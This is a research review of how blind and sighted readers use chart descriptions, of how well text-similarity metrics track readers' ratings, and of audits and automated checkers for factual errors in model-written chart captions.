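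Authors at the time supplied much less than this. Jung and colleagues found that 48% of the alt texts for 752 charts in papers at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, gave only a summary of the topic. They found no alt text for any of 2,518 figures from the main venues for visualization research.

The interviews are useful because participants heard several kinds of text and could explain what each one lacked. But they were young, with an average age of 28.6, and only one had low vision, who can't represent everyone who reads partly by sight. For example, a reader who can follow a line but not read its labels might want the axis values first and skip the trend.

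### What sighted readers want, and what they remember

Designers often keep text on charts to a minimum for fear of clutter. Stokes, Setlur and colleagues (2022), in *Striking a Balance*, tested whether readers share that fear. They recruited 512 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the 302 who passed the comprehension checks and gave usable answers. Each person ranked four versions of a line chart. The first had no text beyond its axes, the second had a title and one note, the third told a story through several notes, and the fourth was a written paragraph with no chart. Participants also ranked versions that differed less, from a title alone to a title with two notes.

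The chart with the most annotations came first in both rankings. This held even among the quarter of readers with the strongest preference for visual information, who gave it an average rank of 1.37, where 1 is best. They put the bare chart and the paragraph almost tied for last, at 3.23 and 3.21. Across all readers, 42 people (14%) ranked the paragraph first, many of them because they found it clearer or more precise. Fifteen preferred the bare chart, including four who wanted to draw their own conclusions, a wish that was much more common among the blind readers.

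These rankings don't separate the amount of text from its content. The heavily annotated chart and the paragraph both included outside context, which sighted readers had liked in the earlier study. Some of their appeal may come from that context, and a chart with just as many notes about averages might rank lower.

In the second part of the experiment, readers studied a chart with text at known levels, then wrote up to three takeaways after the chart disappeared. Of the 736 takeaways, 446 were about trends. Readers wrote about trends whether or not the text mentioned them, presumably because the trends were visible in the chart. Level 4 text influenced the takeaways much more than text about trends did. The odds that a takeaway contained outside context were about six times as high after Level 4 text as after Level 1 or Level 2 text, and about three times as high as after Level 3 text.

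This suggests why the same sentence can be more useful to some readers than to others. "Attendance climbed, apart from a dip in 2023" adds little for a sighted reader, who can see this from the line on the museum chart, but it may be the most valuable sentence in the description for a blind reader.

*How Do Captions Affect Visualization Reading?* (Zhu, Cheng and Wu, 2022) found that the wording of a caption can still change what sighted readers notice. The study used four line charts and 101 participants. Nine students first marked the most and second most prominent features of each chart. The researchers then wrote captions about one of these features in either a statistical (Level 2) or perceptual (Level 3) style. For a chart of Taiwan's exports, the statistical caption gave the lowest and highest values and their years, while the perceptual one described the same change as a dramatic drop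 and a rebound. Participants saw each chart with one of these captions or none, and wrote down a takeaway after the chart disappeared, for a total of 404 takeaways.

People generally remembered the most prominent feature of a single-line chart without a caption. A caption made them more likely to mention the less prominent feature, and on charts with several lines it helped with both. Statistical wording worked better for the most prominent feature of a single line, while perceptual wording worked better on charts with several lines. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise authors to give figures for an obvious peak and to describe the shape of anything harder to spot.

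The team added values to the perceptual captions to keep both styles equally specific, so the study didn't cleanly separate the styles and instead compared numbers alone with numbers plus words like "rebound". It used only two charts of each kind, so the result could also depend on those particular charts. The result fits the blind readers' request for trends with numbers attached, but no blind reader took part in this comparison.

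### Liking a text and learning from it

In both experiments with sighted readers, people's reports of how much they relied on the text were a poor guide to its effect on them. Level 4 notes had a large effect on what Stokes and colleagues' readers took away, but those readers didn't report relying significantly more on text that contained them. When a caption described the lesser feature of a single-line chart, Zhu's participants said they relied more on the perceptual version, but how often they mentioned the feature did not differ significantly between the two versions.

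The studies of blind readers depend on what people said they wanted. Lundgard and Satyanarayan didn't ask their blind readers questions about the data after they read a description. Someone might rank a list of averages first and still come away with a wrong idea of the trend, or dislike an explanation and remember the data better because of it. Jung's interviewers did ask what participants had learned from each chart, but they didn't score the answers. In the map experiment, blind participants preferred the text map and performed better with it, so preference and performance can agree, but researchers need to measure both to find out when they do.

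Zhu's team counted a takeaway as a success if it mentioned the feature in the caption, which doesn't show that the reader understood it. A reader who wrote that exports rebounded in 2010 would pass, even without knowing whether they had recovered to their old level.

People also wrote the texts in all four studies, and nobody planted errors in them, so the rankings show which kinds of content readers value when they have no particular reason to doubt it. A model's Level 2 text might be full of wrong figures, which readers who asked for statistics would not want. Later trials address how readers rate machine-written captions.

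Later papers have tended to cite the 2021 ranking without rerunning the study. *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* (2026) states that user studies "consistently" favour descriptions that combine levels, and that readers often consider Level 4 the least useful, but the study it cites for this is Lundgard and Satyanarayan's. Nobody appears to have repeated the ranking with new blind readers in 2025 or 2026. The 63% figure still comes from 19 people, who all answered before chatbots that describe images were in common use. Readers who can now ask follow-up questions may want different things from the first description.

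### Should a description interpret the chart?

The museum chart illustrates the case for interpretation. A listener who hears only that attendance fell by 13,000 in 2023 may conclude that the museum was losing its appeal. If the main hall was shut for repairs, a clause saying so would prevent this mistake. Sighted readers often get such context from a note on the chart, and many of them value it. Leaving it out of the alt text to keep the description neutral would give blind readers less information than sighted readers.

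An explanation printed on the chart is part of its content, so a blind reader should get it, in a sentence such as "A note at 2023 reads 'main hall closed'." The disagreement is mostly about explanations that the writer or the model adds from other sources.

The objection to descriptions that interpret the data is that they can settle its meaning before readers have thought about it. Sighted readers can be influenced this way even with the chart in view. *Why More Text is (Often) Better* (2022) describes experiments in which a slanted title made readers more likely to recall its message than other information in the chart. Stokes and colleagues add that readers in this line of research noticed the slant only when it was very blatant. Their own experiment gives another reason for caution. Its charts paired invented data with plausible commentary based on Wikipedia articles, and one participant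 reported that a tech boom in the early 1980s had led to a huge increase in household incomes.

Sighted readers have some protection against a misleading description because they can see the chart. Stokes and colleagues recount an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which the text stressed a minor feature of a chart, but readers tended to report a more prominent feature that they saw. Blind readers who have only alt text can't check it against the chart. If the alt text attributes the 2023 dip to ticket prices, even a data table won't show them whether prices went up. The risk is greater with a model that fills gaps with familiar stories, as GPT4-turbo did when it attributed nonexistent low points to an economic crisis.

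It is unclear how much text changes readers' judgement. In two experiments in *The Role of Text in Visualizations* (Stokes, 2024), annotations had only a small effect on what readers predicted from a chart. They had a large effect on how biased readers thought the chart's author was, especially when the text made a prediction that didn't match the chart. These results suggest that fears of text manipulating readers are a little exaggerated, at least for people who can see the data, and that readers trust an author somewhat less when the text includes interpretation they don't want.

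Removing Level 4 doesn't make a description neutral, however. Level 3 sentences also involve a choice of words, and Lundgard and Satyanarayan's own examples include "extreme drop", the kind of phrase Jung and colleagues advise against because their participants heard opinion in it. A writer who reports the museum's overall rise but omits the dip also steers the listener, at least as much as one who mentions the repairs. *GeoVisA11y* argues that any fixed alt text makes its users accept the creator's interpretation, since they can't explore the data. On that view, providing the data matters more than cutting the explanation.

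Some of the blind readers who objected to interpretation seem to have objected to where it appeared in the description. One wanted "time and space to interpret the numbers for myself before I read the analysis", which implies that the analysis is welcome afterwards. One of Jung's participants liked getting a brief description before a detailed one, so that people who wanted only the basics could stop there. Putting the explanation last, with its own label and a source, would meet much of the objection, because readers could skip it and would know whose view it was.

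Software can also let readers choose what a description contains. *Customization is Key* (2023) presents a system that breaks a chart description into small pieces, which users can switch on or off, shorten or reorder. Thirteen blind and low-vision screen reader users tried it and said that this control was crucial to their independence when working with data. Many screen reader users seem to want such control. In a survey of 60 of them for *Increasing Agency of Screen-Reader Users in Consuming Information From Online Data Visualizations*, 75% wanted to customize alt text and 73% data tables.

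An ordinary alt attribute can't do any of this because it holds one text for everybody, so somebody still has to choose a default. The evidence favours alt text that names the chart and its axes, gives the trend with its main figures, and then points to a table. Any explanation from outside the chart can go in the article itself, where blind and sighted readers get the same version.

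## Similarity scores compared with readers' ratings

Developers can't ask blind readers about every version of a captioning system, so they usually compute a score. Most scores are reference-based, meaning they measure how similar the generated caption is to a reference text. Reference-free scores compare the caption with the image instead. Either kind helps blind readers only if the captions they find useful tend to score well. Researchers have checked this with blind and low-vision raters for photographs and other images from Wikipedia, but not for charts.

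### How the scores are computed

BLEU dates from 2002 and was designed for machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n words in a row. For each n from 1 to 4, p is the share of the caption's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram earns credit only as often as the reference contains it, a rule that Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, list as "clipping". The formula is:

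BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The part after BP is the geometric mean of the four shares, so a single zero makes the score zero. BP is a brevity penalty, which stops very short captions from scoring well. If the caption has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) when c is smaller. For a caption half as long as its reference, the penalty cuts the score to 37% of what it would otherwise be. BLEU-1, BLEU-2 and BLEU-3 are based on runs of up to one, two and three words, respectively.

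ROUGE comes from research on summaries and mainly measures how much of the reference the caption covers. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. METEOR matches single words, counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches, and lowers the score when the matched words are in a different order.

BERTScore can also give credit for words that are close in meaning, such as "visitors" and "attendance". It uses BERT, a language model, to convert each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the sentence around it. BERTScore pairs each caption word with the most similar word in the reference and averages the similarities to get precision. Pairing each reference word with the most similar caption word gives recall, and the F1 score combines the two. BLEURT uses a version of BERT trained on people's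 ratings of how similar two texts are. Its scores usually run from a little below 0 to a little above 1, but poor matches can score much lower.

CLIPScore needs no reference. It relies on CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its accompanying text similar embeddings. The score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, with negative values set to zero:

CLIPScore = max(cos(image, caption), 0)

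### Same words, opposite meaning

Suppose the reference caption is "A outperforms B" and a model writes the false caption "B outperforms A". All three of its words appear in the reference, so its BLEU-1 score, which measures one-word overlap, is 100%. Neither of its two-word runs, "B outperforms" and "outperforms A", appears in the reference, so its BLEU-2 score is zero.

Counting longer runs of words catches the swap only because the sentence is so short. If the reference is "In every year from 2020 to 2024, A outperforms B", swapping A and B still leaves all ten words matching, along with 6 of the 9 two-word runs, 5 of the 8 three-word runs and 4 of the 7 four-word runs. BLEU is the fourth root of 1 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7, which is 0.70. The table compares the swapped caption with a true caption in different words, using METEOR's original 2005 formula and the version of ROUGE-L that balances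 precision and recall.

| Caption | True? | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In every year from 2020 to 2024, B outperforms A | No | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| B trails A throughout the period | Yes | 0 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The more content two sentences share, the less a swapped word lowers their similarity score. Chart captions share a lot of content, since they repeat titles, units and dates, and many of the errors Tang and colleagues found in *VisText* change only a word or two, such as "rose" to "fell" or one bar's name to another's.

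Embeddings help more with the second caption than with the first. BERTScore should score "trails" as related to "outperforms", but Oliva and colleagues warn that such scores can also be high for sentences with opposite meanings, for example when one adds a "not". *ChartFI* (2026), a benchmark for chart descriptions, also criticises BLEU and BERTScore for rewarding deceptive word overlap.

Similarity scores may still be good enough to spot a bad system. Oliva and colleagues cite a 2017 finding that word-overlap scores could identify poor systems but struggled to tell medium-quality text from good text. Identifying poor systems was more useful when captioning models often produced nonsense than it is now, when most of their captions are fluent.

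### The score inherits the reference

A similarity score is calculated against a reference caption, so a model can score lower for including true information that the reference's writer left out. If the reference for the museum chart reads "Attendance peaked in 2024 at 74,000," a model that writes exactly this gets a BLEU of 1. If it first adds "This line chart shows yearly museum visitors", the score falls to 0.38, because the seven new words match nothing in the reference. The addition is true, and many of Jung's blind participants wanted this kind of opening, but it lowers the score more than swapping A and B did. ROUGE's coverage of the reference would stay at 100%, so the effect of the addition also depends on which score is used.

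An opening sentence that describes the chart's construction (Level 1 text) scores badly against Pew's summaries, which rarely include such descriptions, and better against VisText's. If the references contained a lot of Level 1 text, a caption would lose points for omitting that sentence. *ChartCap* notes a related problem in which an accurate caption can lose points because its reference is wrong or too brief.

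MatplotAlt's evaluation shows how much this can matter for charts. Nylund and colleagues checked captions for errors and also scored their similarity to VisText's human-written captions. The table lists those scores beside the counts of correct captions.

| System | BERTScore F1 | BLEURT | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisText's trained model, image and table | 0.916 | −0.265 | 3 |
| MatplotAlt's rules | 0.885 | −0.153 | 48 |
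| GPT4-turbo, image | 0.883 | −0.144 | 10 |
| GPT4-turbo, image and table | 0.883 | −0.137 | 33 |
| GPT4-turbo, image and rule-written text | 0.888 | −0.094 | 45 |
| GPT4-turbo, image, table and rule-written text | 0.887 | −0.100 | 50 |

BERTScore ranks the system with three correct captions first, by a wide margin. Its scores for GPT4-turbo's worst and best sets of captions differ by only 0.004, although one set has five times as many correct captions as the other. BLEURT does better and ranks the trained model last, but it also ranks the rule-based system, which had 48 correct captions, below GPT4-turbo working from the image alone, which had 10.

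The trained model had learned from VisText's captions, so it wrote in their style. Its lead came from higher precision, at 0.939 against 0.871 for GPT4-turbo with all three inputs. GPT4-turbo had slightly higher recall, at 0.902 against 0.895. Its captions covered slightly more of the reference captions' content but lost points for including other content.

The trained model's captions lost marks mostly for omissions, not for factual errors. BERTScore was therefore wrong mainly in giving high scores to captions that contained very little information. These ratings came from researchers, so they don't show how blind readers would have rated the captions.

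### What authors' own alt text leaves out

Alt text that authors wrote for readers who can't see the chart could provide better references. Chintalapati, Bragg and Wang (2022) collected such texts from research on human-computer interaction (HCI) in *A Dataset of Alt Texts from HCI Publications* and suggested using them to evaluate captioning models.

In a trial run on 5,000 papers from all fields, the team found only one descriptive alt text. They then turned to two conferences that ask authors for alt text, CHI and ASSETS, and to other papers by people who had published there. Of 25,218 PDFs, 19,500 could be converted, and only 897 of those had any usable alt text. The team discarded file names and anything under 80 characters, which left 3,386 texts. Of these, 547 described charts, and they contained 2,127 sentences in total.

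Annotators with training in maths, statistics or materials science labelled every sentence of the chart texts using the four levels. Two of them labelled the first 100 texts and agreed 87.6% of the time. One person then labelled the rest.

The vast majority of the texts had Level 1 content, such as the chart type and axes. Half mentioned extremes or outliers (Level 2), and only 31% stated a major trend or comparison (Level 3). More than a third had neither Level 2 nor Level 3 content, so a blind reader would learn what had been plotted but nothing about the results. Roughly equal numbers of texts had Level 1, 2 or 3 as their highest level, which means few can have reached Level 4. The shares for Levels 2 and 3 didn't change significantly between 2010 and 2020.

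Blind readers in the 2021 ranking study rated trends among the most useful content. If these alt texts were used as references, a caption that stated the trend would get no credit for it in about seven in ten cases, and its BLEU score would drop because of the extra words. Alt text from other fields is unlikely to be better, since these authors came from the field most concerned with accessibility.

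Chintalapati and colleagues caution that a missing level doesn't make an alt text bad, because readers want different things. Their labels may be more useful than the texts. They used the labels to train a classifier that identified the levels in a sentence with 91% accuracy, and they suggest using it to show authors what their drafts lack. This check needs no reference text, but it can't verify whether a stated trend is true.

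### Blind and sighted raters judge the same descriptions

To find out whose preferences a score reflects, researchers need blind and sighted readers to rate the same texts. Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) collected such ratings in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*. They paired each of 18 images from Wikimedia Commons with three of 17 Wikipedia articles. A picture of a church, for example, appeared with the articles on building materials, roofs and the Christian cross. Crowd workers wrote 272 descriptions, averaging about 25 words each, for people who couldn't see the images.

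Sixteen blind and low-vision people, only one of whom had low vision, rated 68 of these descriptions within their articles. Each description got four ratings. Fifty-nine sighted people also rated descriptions, first without the image and then with it. Everyone used five-point scales for overall quality, how well they could imagine the image, whether the details were relevant, whether there was too much irrelevant detail, and how well the image fitted the article. (Sighted people skipped the question about imagining the image once they could see it.)

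The two groups' ratings were significantly correlated on every question, so the groups broadly agreed about which descriptions were good. However, only the blind and low-vision raters tended to prefer longer descriptions.

*Reference-Based Metrics Are Biased Against Blind and Low-Vision Users’ Image Description Preferences* (Kapur and Kreiss, 2024) used these ratings to test BLEU-1 to BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L. Each metric scored each of the 68 descriptions against the others for the same image in the same article. Kapur and Kreiss calculated the Pearson correlation between scores and ratings, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no linear relationship. All six metrics correlated more strongly with the sighted ratings than with the blind and low-vision ratings, and the correlations with sighted ratings were more often statistically significant.

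Kapur and Kreiss think length is part of the reason. None of the six scores correlated significantly with how long a description was, so none reflected the preference for longer ones. BLEU penalises a caption for being shorter than its reference, but doesn't reward detail beyond what the reference contains.

Context was the second factor they examined. They repeated the comparison with references pooled from all of an image's articles, so a description of the church written for "Roof" could be scored against one written for "Christian cross". Correlations with blind and low-vision readers' ratings mostly fell, while those with sighted readers' ratings tended to rise. But METEOR and ROUGE-L correlated better with both groups' ratings when the references came from the right article, whereas BLEU-1 and BLEU-2 correlated worse.

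With more reference captions, METEOR, ROUGE-L, BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 tracked both groups' ratings better, but BLEU-1 and BLEU-2 tracked them less well. Earlier work had suggested using about five references per image. Obeid and Hoque's chart dataset has only one summary per chart, so scores based on it may be even less reliable than these.

The evidence for bias is suggestive but weaker than the paper's title implies. The six results aren't independent, because they all come from the same 68 descriptions and the same raters, and Kapur and Kreiss don't report testing whether the gap between the two groups is significant. Noise could also explain the gap. An average of four ratings is noisy, which weakens any correlation. The 68 descriptions were the ones sighted people had rated most often, so the sighted averages may rest on more ratings and be less noisy.

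### Scores that compare the caption with the image

CLIPScore doesn't use a reference description, so it avoids the reference's omissions, but it gives an image and a description the same score wherever they appear. Kreiss and colleagues give the example of a picture of a park with a gazebo in the middle and a sculpture in front. A description of the gazebo suits an article on gazebos but is little help in one on sculpture.

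Among blind and low-vision participants, relevance to the article predicted the overall rating about as strongly as being able to imagine the image did, and each had an effect independent of the other.

CLIPScore was higher for descriptions paired with the right image, averaging 0.73, than for the same descriptions shuffled among the images, which averaged 0.43. But among the correctly paired descriptions, it had no significant correlation with overall ratings. The correlation was 0.08 for blind and low-vision raters, −0.01 for sighted raters who did not see the image, and 0.14 for sighted raters who did.

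A second score, SPURTS, measures the style of a text without using the image. It correlated significantly with blind and low-vision raters' overall ratings, but mostly because both tended to be higher for longer texts. Length alone explained 15% of the variation in those ratings, and adding SPURTS raised that to only about 17%. A captioning model could do well on such a score by writing more, even if none of it was true.

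Nylund and colleagues tried a reference-free score on charts, using BLIP, a model that estimates the probability that a text matches an image. On VisText charts, every set of captions averaged above 0.9975, including the set GPT4-turbo wrote from the image alone, which was mostly wrong. Scores varied more on the harder gallery figures, where the rule-written captions scored lowest, in line with the error counts. But GPT4-turbo's captions scored higher when it worked from the image alone than when it also had the rule-written text, even though more of its captions were correct with that text. BLIP seems to detect whether a caption is about the right chart, and almost any caption from a working system will be.

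### Two attempts to repair CLIPScore

Kreiss and colleagues added context to the formula, so that a description scores higher if it is similar to the article and if it captures what the image adds to the article. The correlation with blind and low-vision raters' overall ratings rose from 0.08 to 0.20. It rose further for sighted raters, to 0.24 without the image and 0.33 with it. The new score therefore matched both groups' ratings more closely than the old one did, but it still matched sighted raters' better.

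Zur, Kreiss and colleagues (2024), in *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions*, studied the purpose of the text rather than context. They use "caption" only for text that accompanies an image and "description" for text that replaces it. One photograph's caption gives the name Jimi Hendrix, a venue and a date, while its description is of him playing an electric guitar in a black-and-white image. The original CLIP scored the description higher than the caption for 49.4% of images, which is no better than chance.

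The team trained CLIP further on Concadia, a dataset of 96,918 images that each have a caption and a description, so that it would score the description higher. The best versions did so about 90% of the time. The correlation between their scores and blind and low-vision raters' overall ratings rose to between 0.20 and 0.29, depending on the training method. The correlation with ratings of how well they could imagine the image rose from 0.10 to between 0.26 and 0.34. Judgements about irrelevant detail didn't improve, which makes sense because the training ignored the surrounding article. The retrained models also became worse at recognising what was in an image, by around 10 percentage points on some tests even with the gentler training method.

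This is real progress from a very low base, but a correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in ratings, roughly half of what description length alone explains. The raters were the same 16 people as before, so both changes still need testing on new readers and images. *ContextRef* (Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) has since provided a benchmark for such tests, with human ratings made in context and ten checks for weaknesses in a score.

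### From photographs to charts

Word overlap is calculated the same way for any kind of image, so a false caption can score 0.70 for a chart as easily as for a photograph. Any score based on a reference will also be higher for captions that include what the reference's writer included. These are the safest conclusions to carry over from photographs to charts, and MatplotAlt's results with actual charts support them.

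The bias towards sighted readers is harder to generalise from photographs to charts. The two groups mostly agreed about photographs, but on charts sighted readers valued Level 4 content far more than blind readers did. The bias could therefore be larger for charts, but its direction would depend on the reference captions. References full of background and explanation would shift scores towards sighted readers' preferences, while VisText's captions, which have no Level 4 content, might shift them towards blind readers' preferences.

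Readers probably prefer longer descriptions only up to a point. Kreiss's descriptions ranged from 13 to 541 characters, so the longest were about three or four sentences. That is consistent with the length most of Jung's participants suggested for charts, but it isn't evidence that readers would prefer *ChartCap*'s 231-word captions.

CLIPScore itself works poorly on charts. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so it would ignore at least two-thirds of an average *ChartCap* caption. It also crops images to the centre, which can remove the vertical axis from a wide chart. The retrained version appears to have learned that proper names are a sign of a caption. That is reasonable for a photograph of a guitarist, but a blind reader needs the names on a bar chart of countries.

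A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that correlates similarity scores for chart captions with ratings from blind or low-vision readers. *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* covers 20 studies found in mid-2025 and criticises the field's heavy reliance on text-overlap scores, which it says capture usefulness and trust poorly. *From Data to Insights* (2026) acknowledges that BLEU may correlate only loosely with what people prefer, but still reports it, partly because it is popular.

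*ChartDiff* (2026), which tests how well models compare pairs of charts, used GPT-5.4 to grade the summaries and found a correlation of 0.91 with human ratings of 300 of them. But the human raters followed the same grading criteria as the model, so the correlation measures agreement on those criteria, not whether they match what blind readers need. Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, asked six blind and low-vision people what makes a good description, then trained a scoring model based partly on their answers. However, the model was built for street scenes, and 25 sighted annotators supplied the human scores.

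Much of the material for a chart study already exists. Lundgard and Satyanarayan's 2021 study produced about a dozen descriptions of each chart, along with rankings by blind and sighted readers. Someone could score the ranked texts against the remaining descriptions of the same chart and see which group's rankings the scores match more closely. The result would be rough, because each ranked text covers only one level of content and sighted people wrote all the references, but it would be the first such comparison to use charts.

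## Audits of factual accuracy

A false caption can get a high similarity score because the score compares the caption only with another text, not with the chart. In an audit, a person or a program splits a caption into claims and checks each one against the chart or its data.

Suppose a model writes of the museum chart, "Attendance rose from 40,000 in 2020 to 74,000 in 2024. It dipped to 52,000 in 2023, when the main hall closed." The first sentence is right. The second gives the figure for 2021 instead of 2023 and adds an explanation that cannot be checked against the chart. An audit could score this caption 67% because two of its three attendance figures are correct, 50% because one of its two sentences is correct, or 0% because the caption as a whole contains an error. It also needs a rule for claims like the one about the closed hall.

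Longer captions are more likely to fail an audit that marks a whole caption wrong for a single error. If each sentence independently had a 95% chance of being correct, a ten-sentence caption would be free of errors only about 60% of the time.

### What annotators found in 2023

In *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) carried out one of the first large audits and named the resulting dataset CHOCOLATE. Each of six systems captioned 100 charts from VisText and 100 from Pew. ChartT5, MatCha and UniChart were small models trained on charts, while OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Bard were general vision-language models. The sixth used DePlot to extract a data table from the image and GPT-4 to write a caption from the table.

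Seven Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed two rounds of test captions marked errors in 5,323 sentences. A worker's judgement of whether a sentence was factual matched the majority judgement 91% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.63, indicating good agreement.

The workers could mark several types of error. A value error is a wrong number, and a label error is a wrong name, such as one bar's label attached to another. A trend error is a wrong direction, while a magnitude error is the right direction but the wrong degree, such as a gentle slope described as "sharp". An out-of-context error is a mention of something that isn't in the chart, and a nonsense error is text that makes no sense. The workers also marked bad grammar, which didn't count as a factual error.

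The table gives the share of sentences and of whole captions with no factual error.

| System | VisText sentences | VisText captions | Pew sentences | Pew captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartT5 | 26% | 17% | 8% | 7% |
| MatCha | 39% | 33% | 17% | 2% |
| UniChart | 57% | 52% | 21% | 3% |
| DePlot and GPT-4 | 49% | 10% | 55% | 17% |
| Bard | 30% | 1% | 57% | 6% |
| GPT-4V | 63% | 17% | 82% | 50% |

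Overall, 82% of the captions had at least one factual error. Huang and colleagues also report errors in 81% of the captions from GPT-4V and Bard combined, but by their counts, the rate was 96% for Bard and 67% for GPT-4V.

On VisText charts, GPT-4V's sentences were the most accurate, but UniChart had three times as many captions without errors. UniChart wrote about 1.6 sentences per chart and GPT-4V wrote 5.7, so each GPT-4V caption had many more chances to contain a mistake.

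GPT-4V did much better on Pew charts than on VisText charts. Pew charts usually print their values, so the model had less to estimate. In a smaller sample, it made value errors in 17 of the 42 sentences that mentioned a value on VisText charts and in 10 of 122 on Pew charts.

CHOCOLATE counts any statement based on information from outside the chart as an error, including true Level 4 statements. But it ignores omissions, so a system can get a low error rate by saying very little, as VisText's trained model did in Nylund and colleagues' tests.

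### Programs that check each sentence

Having people check every caption is slow, so Huang and colleagues also trained a checker called ChartVE. It takes a chart image and one sentence, and estimates whether the chart supports the sentence.

Training ChartVE required examples of true and false statements. For the true ones, the team turned question-and-answer pairs about charts into statements and added sentences from existing captions. They made false ones by replacing a value with another from the same column of the data table, by swapping trend words such as "increase" and "decrease", or by pairing a sentence with the wrong chart. This produced about 595,000 examples. ChartVE's score for a sentence is the model's probability of answering "yes" instead of "no". A caption gets the score of its lowest-scoring sentence, so one false claim is enough to give the whole caption a low score.

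ChartVE beat the other checkers on captions by GPT-4V and Bard, but its scores matched the annotators' judgements only loosely. The correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement on order) was 0.18, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4V as a checker. Given one accurate and one inaccurate caption, ChartVE would have scored the accurate one higher about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did worse than GPT-4V at checking captions from the DePlot system.

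Krichene, Piccinno and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Chart Summarization with ChaTS-Pi*, separated reading the chart from checking the text. Their checker, ChaTS-Critic, first uses DePlot to extract a table from the chart image. A language model, Google's PaLM-2, then receives the table and one sentence, reasons step by step and answers whether the table supports the sentence. It does this eight times, and the share of "yes" answers becomes the sentence's score, f. With a threshold of 0.75, a sentence with seven "yes" answers passes and one with four fails. The score for the whole caption is:

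F = number of sentences that pass ÷ number of sentences

The two-sentence museum caption should score 0.5 if DePlot reads the chart correctly. If DePlot misreads the 2023 point as 52,000, the caption's false figure will look correct.

To test the checker, ten researchers from Google DeepMind who weren't among the paper's authors judged captions of 60 Statista charts. They found that the charts didn't support 40% of the sentences in the human-written reference texts. This is further evidence against using those texts as model answers. Unsupported sentences may also have hurt ChartVE, whose training treated sentences from the same source as true.

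ChaTS-Critic matched the researchers' judgments on 82% of sentences in the reference texts, compared with 60% for marking every sentence as supported. The gain was smaller on PaLM-2's captions, from 75% to 81%. The published figures imply that ChaTS-Critic caught about two-thirds of the unsupported sentences in the reference texts but only half of those in PaLM-2's captions. PaLM-2 both wrote and checked these captions, which may have made the mistakes harder to catch.

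ChaTS-Critic tracked accuracy better than the similarity scores did. On PaLM-2's captions, its correlation with the researchers' verdicts was 0.41, compared with 0.22 for BLEURT and 0.15 for BLEU. Neither of the two lower correlations was statistically significant.

Krichene and colleagues got better results by extracting a table than by having a model judge the image directly. More recent evidence from *ChartFI* favours direct judgement over extracting a table and running code on it, partly because extraction errors carried over into the verdicts.

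### Removing or correcting the errors

A checker can also improve captions before anyone reads them. In Krichene and colleagues' ChaTS-Pi system, a model writes ten captions, ChaTS-Critic removes unsupported sentences from each, and the system keeps the caption that lost the smallest share of its sentences. To test the selection step alone, the researchers judged the chosen captions with all their sentences left in. In these captions, 11% of sentences were unsupported, compared with about 25% in PaLM-2's ordinary captions. The share was 17% when the checker used the original data tables instead of extracted ones, although the originals should have been more reliable. The test used only 60 charts, so these differences may be partly due to chance.

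Deleting an inaccurate sentence can remove useful information without lowering the caption's accuracy score. If the only sentence about the museum's 2023 dip has the wrong figure, deleting it leaves a caption that scores perfectly but no longer mentions the dip.

Huang and colleagues tried to repair sentences instead. Their method, C2TFEC, uses a model they trained to extract a table from the chart. GPT-4 then explains which claims disagree with the table and rewrites the caption with as few changes as possible. One faulty caption listed crime (44%) and rising prices (40%) as the most important issues in a survey. GPT-4V, working from the image, kept the wrong figures and changed their order. C2TFEC replaced them with the correct issues and figures, health and social security (47%) and the environment, climate and energy (39%).

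Annotators checked corrections for 90 charts and found that C2TFEC's corrected captions had about half the error rate of GPT-4V's. But when GPT-4V judged corrections to captions that it and Bard had written, it accepted 61% of its own corrections and only 36% of C2TFEC's. Huang and colleagues therefore advise against having GPT-4V grade its own output. This is a problem for any newer audit in which the same model writes and checks the text.

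### Asking models where their claims come from

*Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?*, published in July 2026, tested three much newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Eliza and Rahman chose 102 charts that came with other material. Forty-two were from the statistics website Our World in Data, with data tables and short texts by experts. Thirty were from VisText, with tables, scene graphs and human-written captions. Twenty were from Chintalapati and colleagues' collection, with alt text by the charts' authors. Ten were from Olli, a tool for making charts accessible, with specifications and outlines for screen readers.

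Each model described each chart under four conditions:

- the image with all the accompanying material
- the material without the image
- the image alone
- the image alone, with a prompt saying that the other material existed but had been withheld

This gave 102 × 4 × 3 = 1,224 descriptions. Before writing, the model rated how much evidence it had from 0 to 5. It then had to label every claim.

DIRECT means that the claim appears in the supplied evidence, as the figure of 74,000 visitors in 2024 does in the museum's data table. DERIVED means that the model worked the claim out, such as the fall of 13,000 in 2023. SPECULATIVE means that the claim draws on outside knowledge, as the explanation about the main hall would, though such a claim can still be true. The first two labels overlap because the prompt listed anything "directly calculable" under DIRECT but also listed calculations under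 DERIVED. The museum's average of 55,000 could therefore take either label.

The models assigned these labels to their own claims, and nobody independently checked the labels, so a label may not show where a claim came from. For example, a model could take a figure from memory and label it DIRECT.

The prompt also asked for sections on the chart's context, its subject area and its "Real-World Significance", the last of which was to include who is affected and what would happen if the trend continued. Across all conditions, the models labelled 73.9% of the claims in "Real-World Significance" SPECULATIVE, compared with 13.8% in the section on context. The speculative share in "Real-World Significance" stayed high even when the models had everything available.

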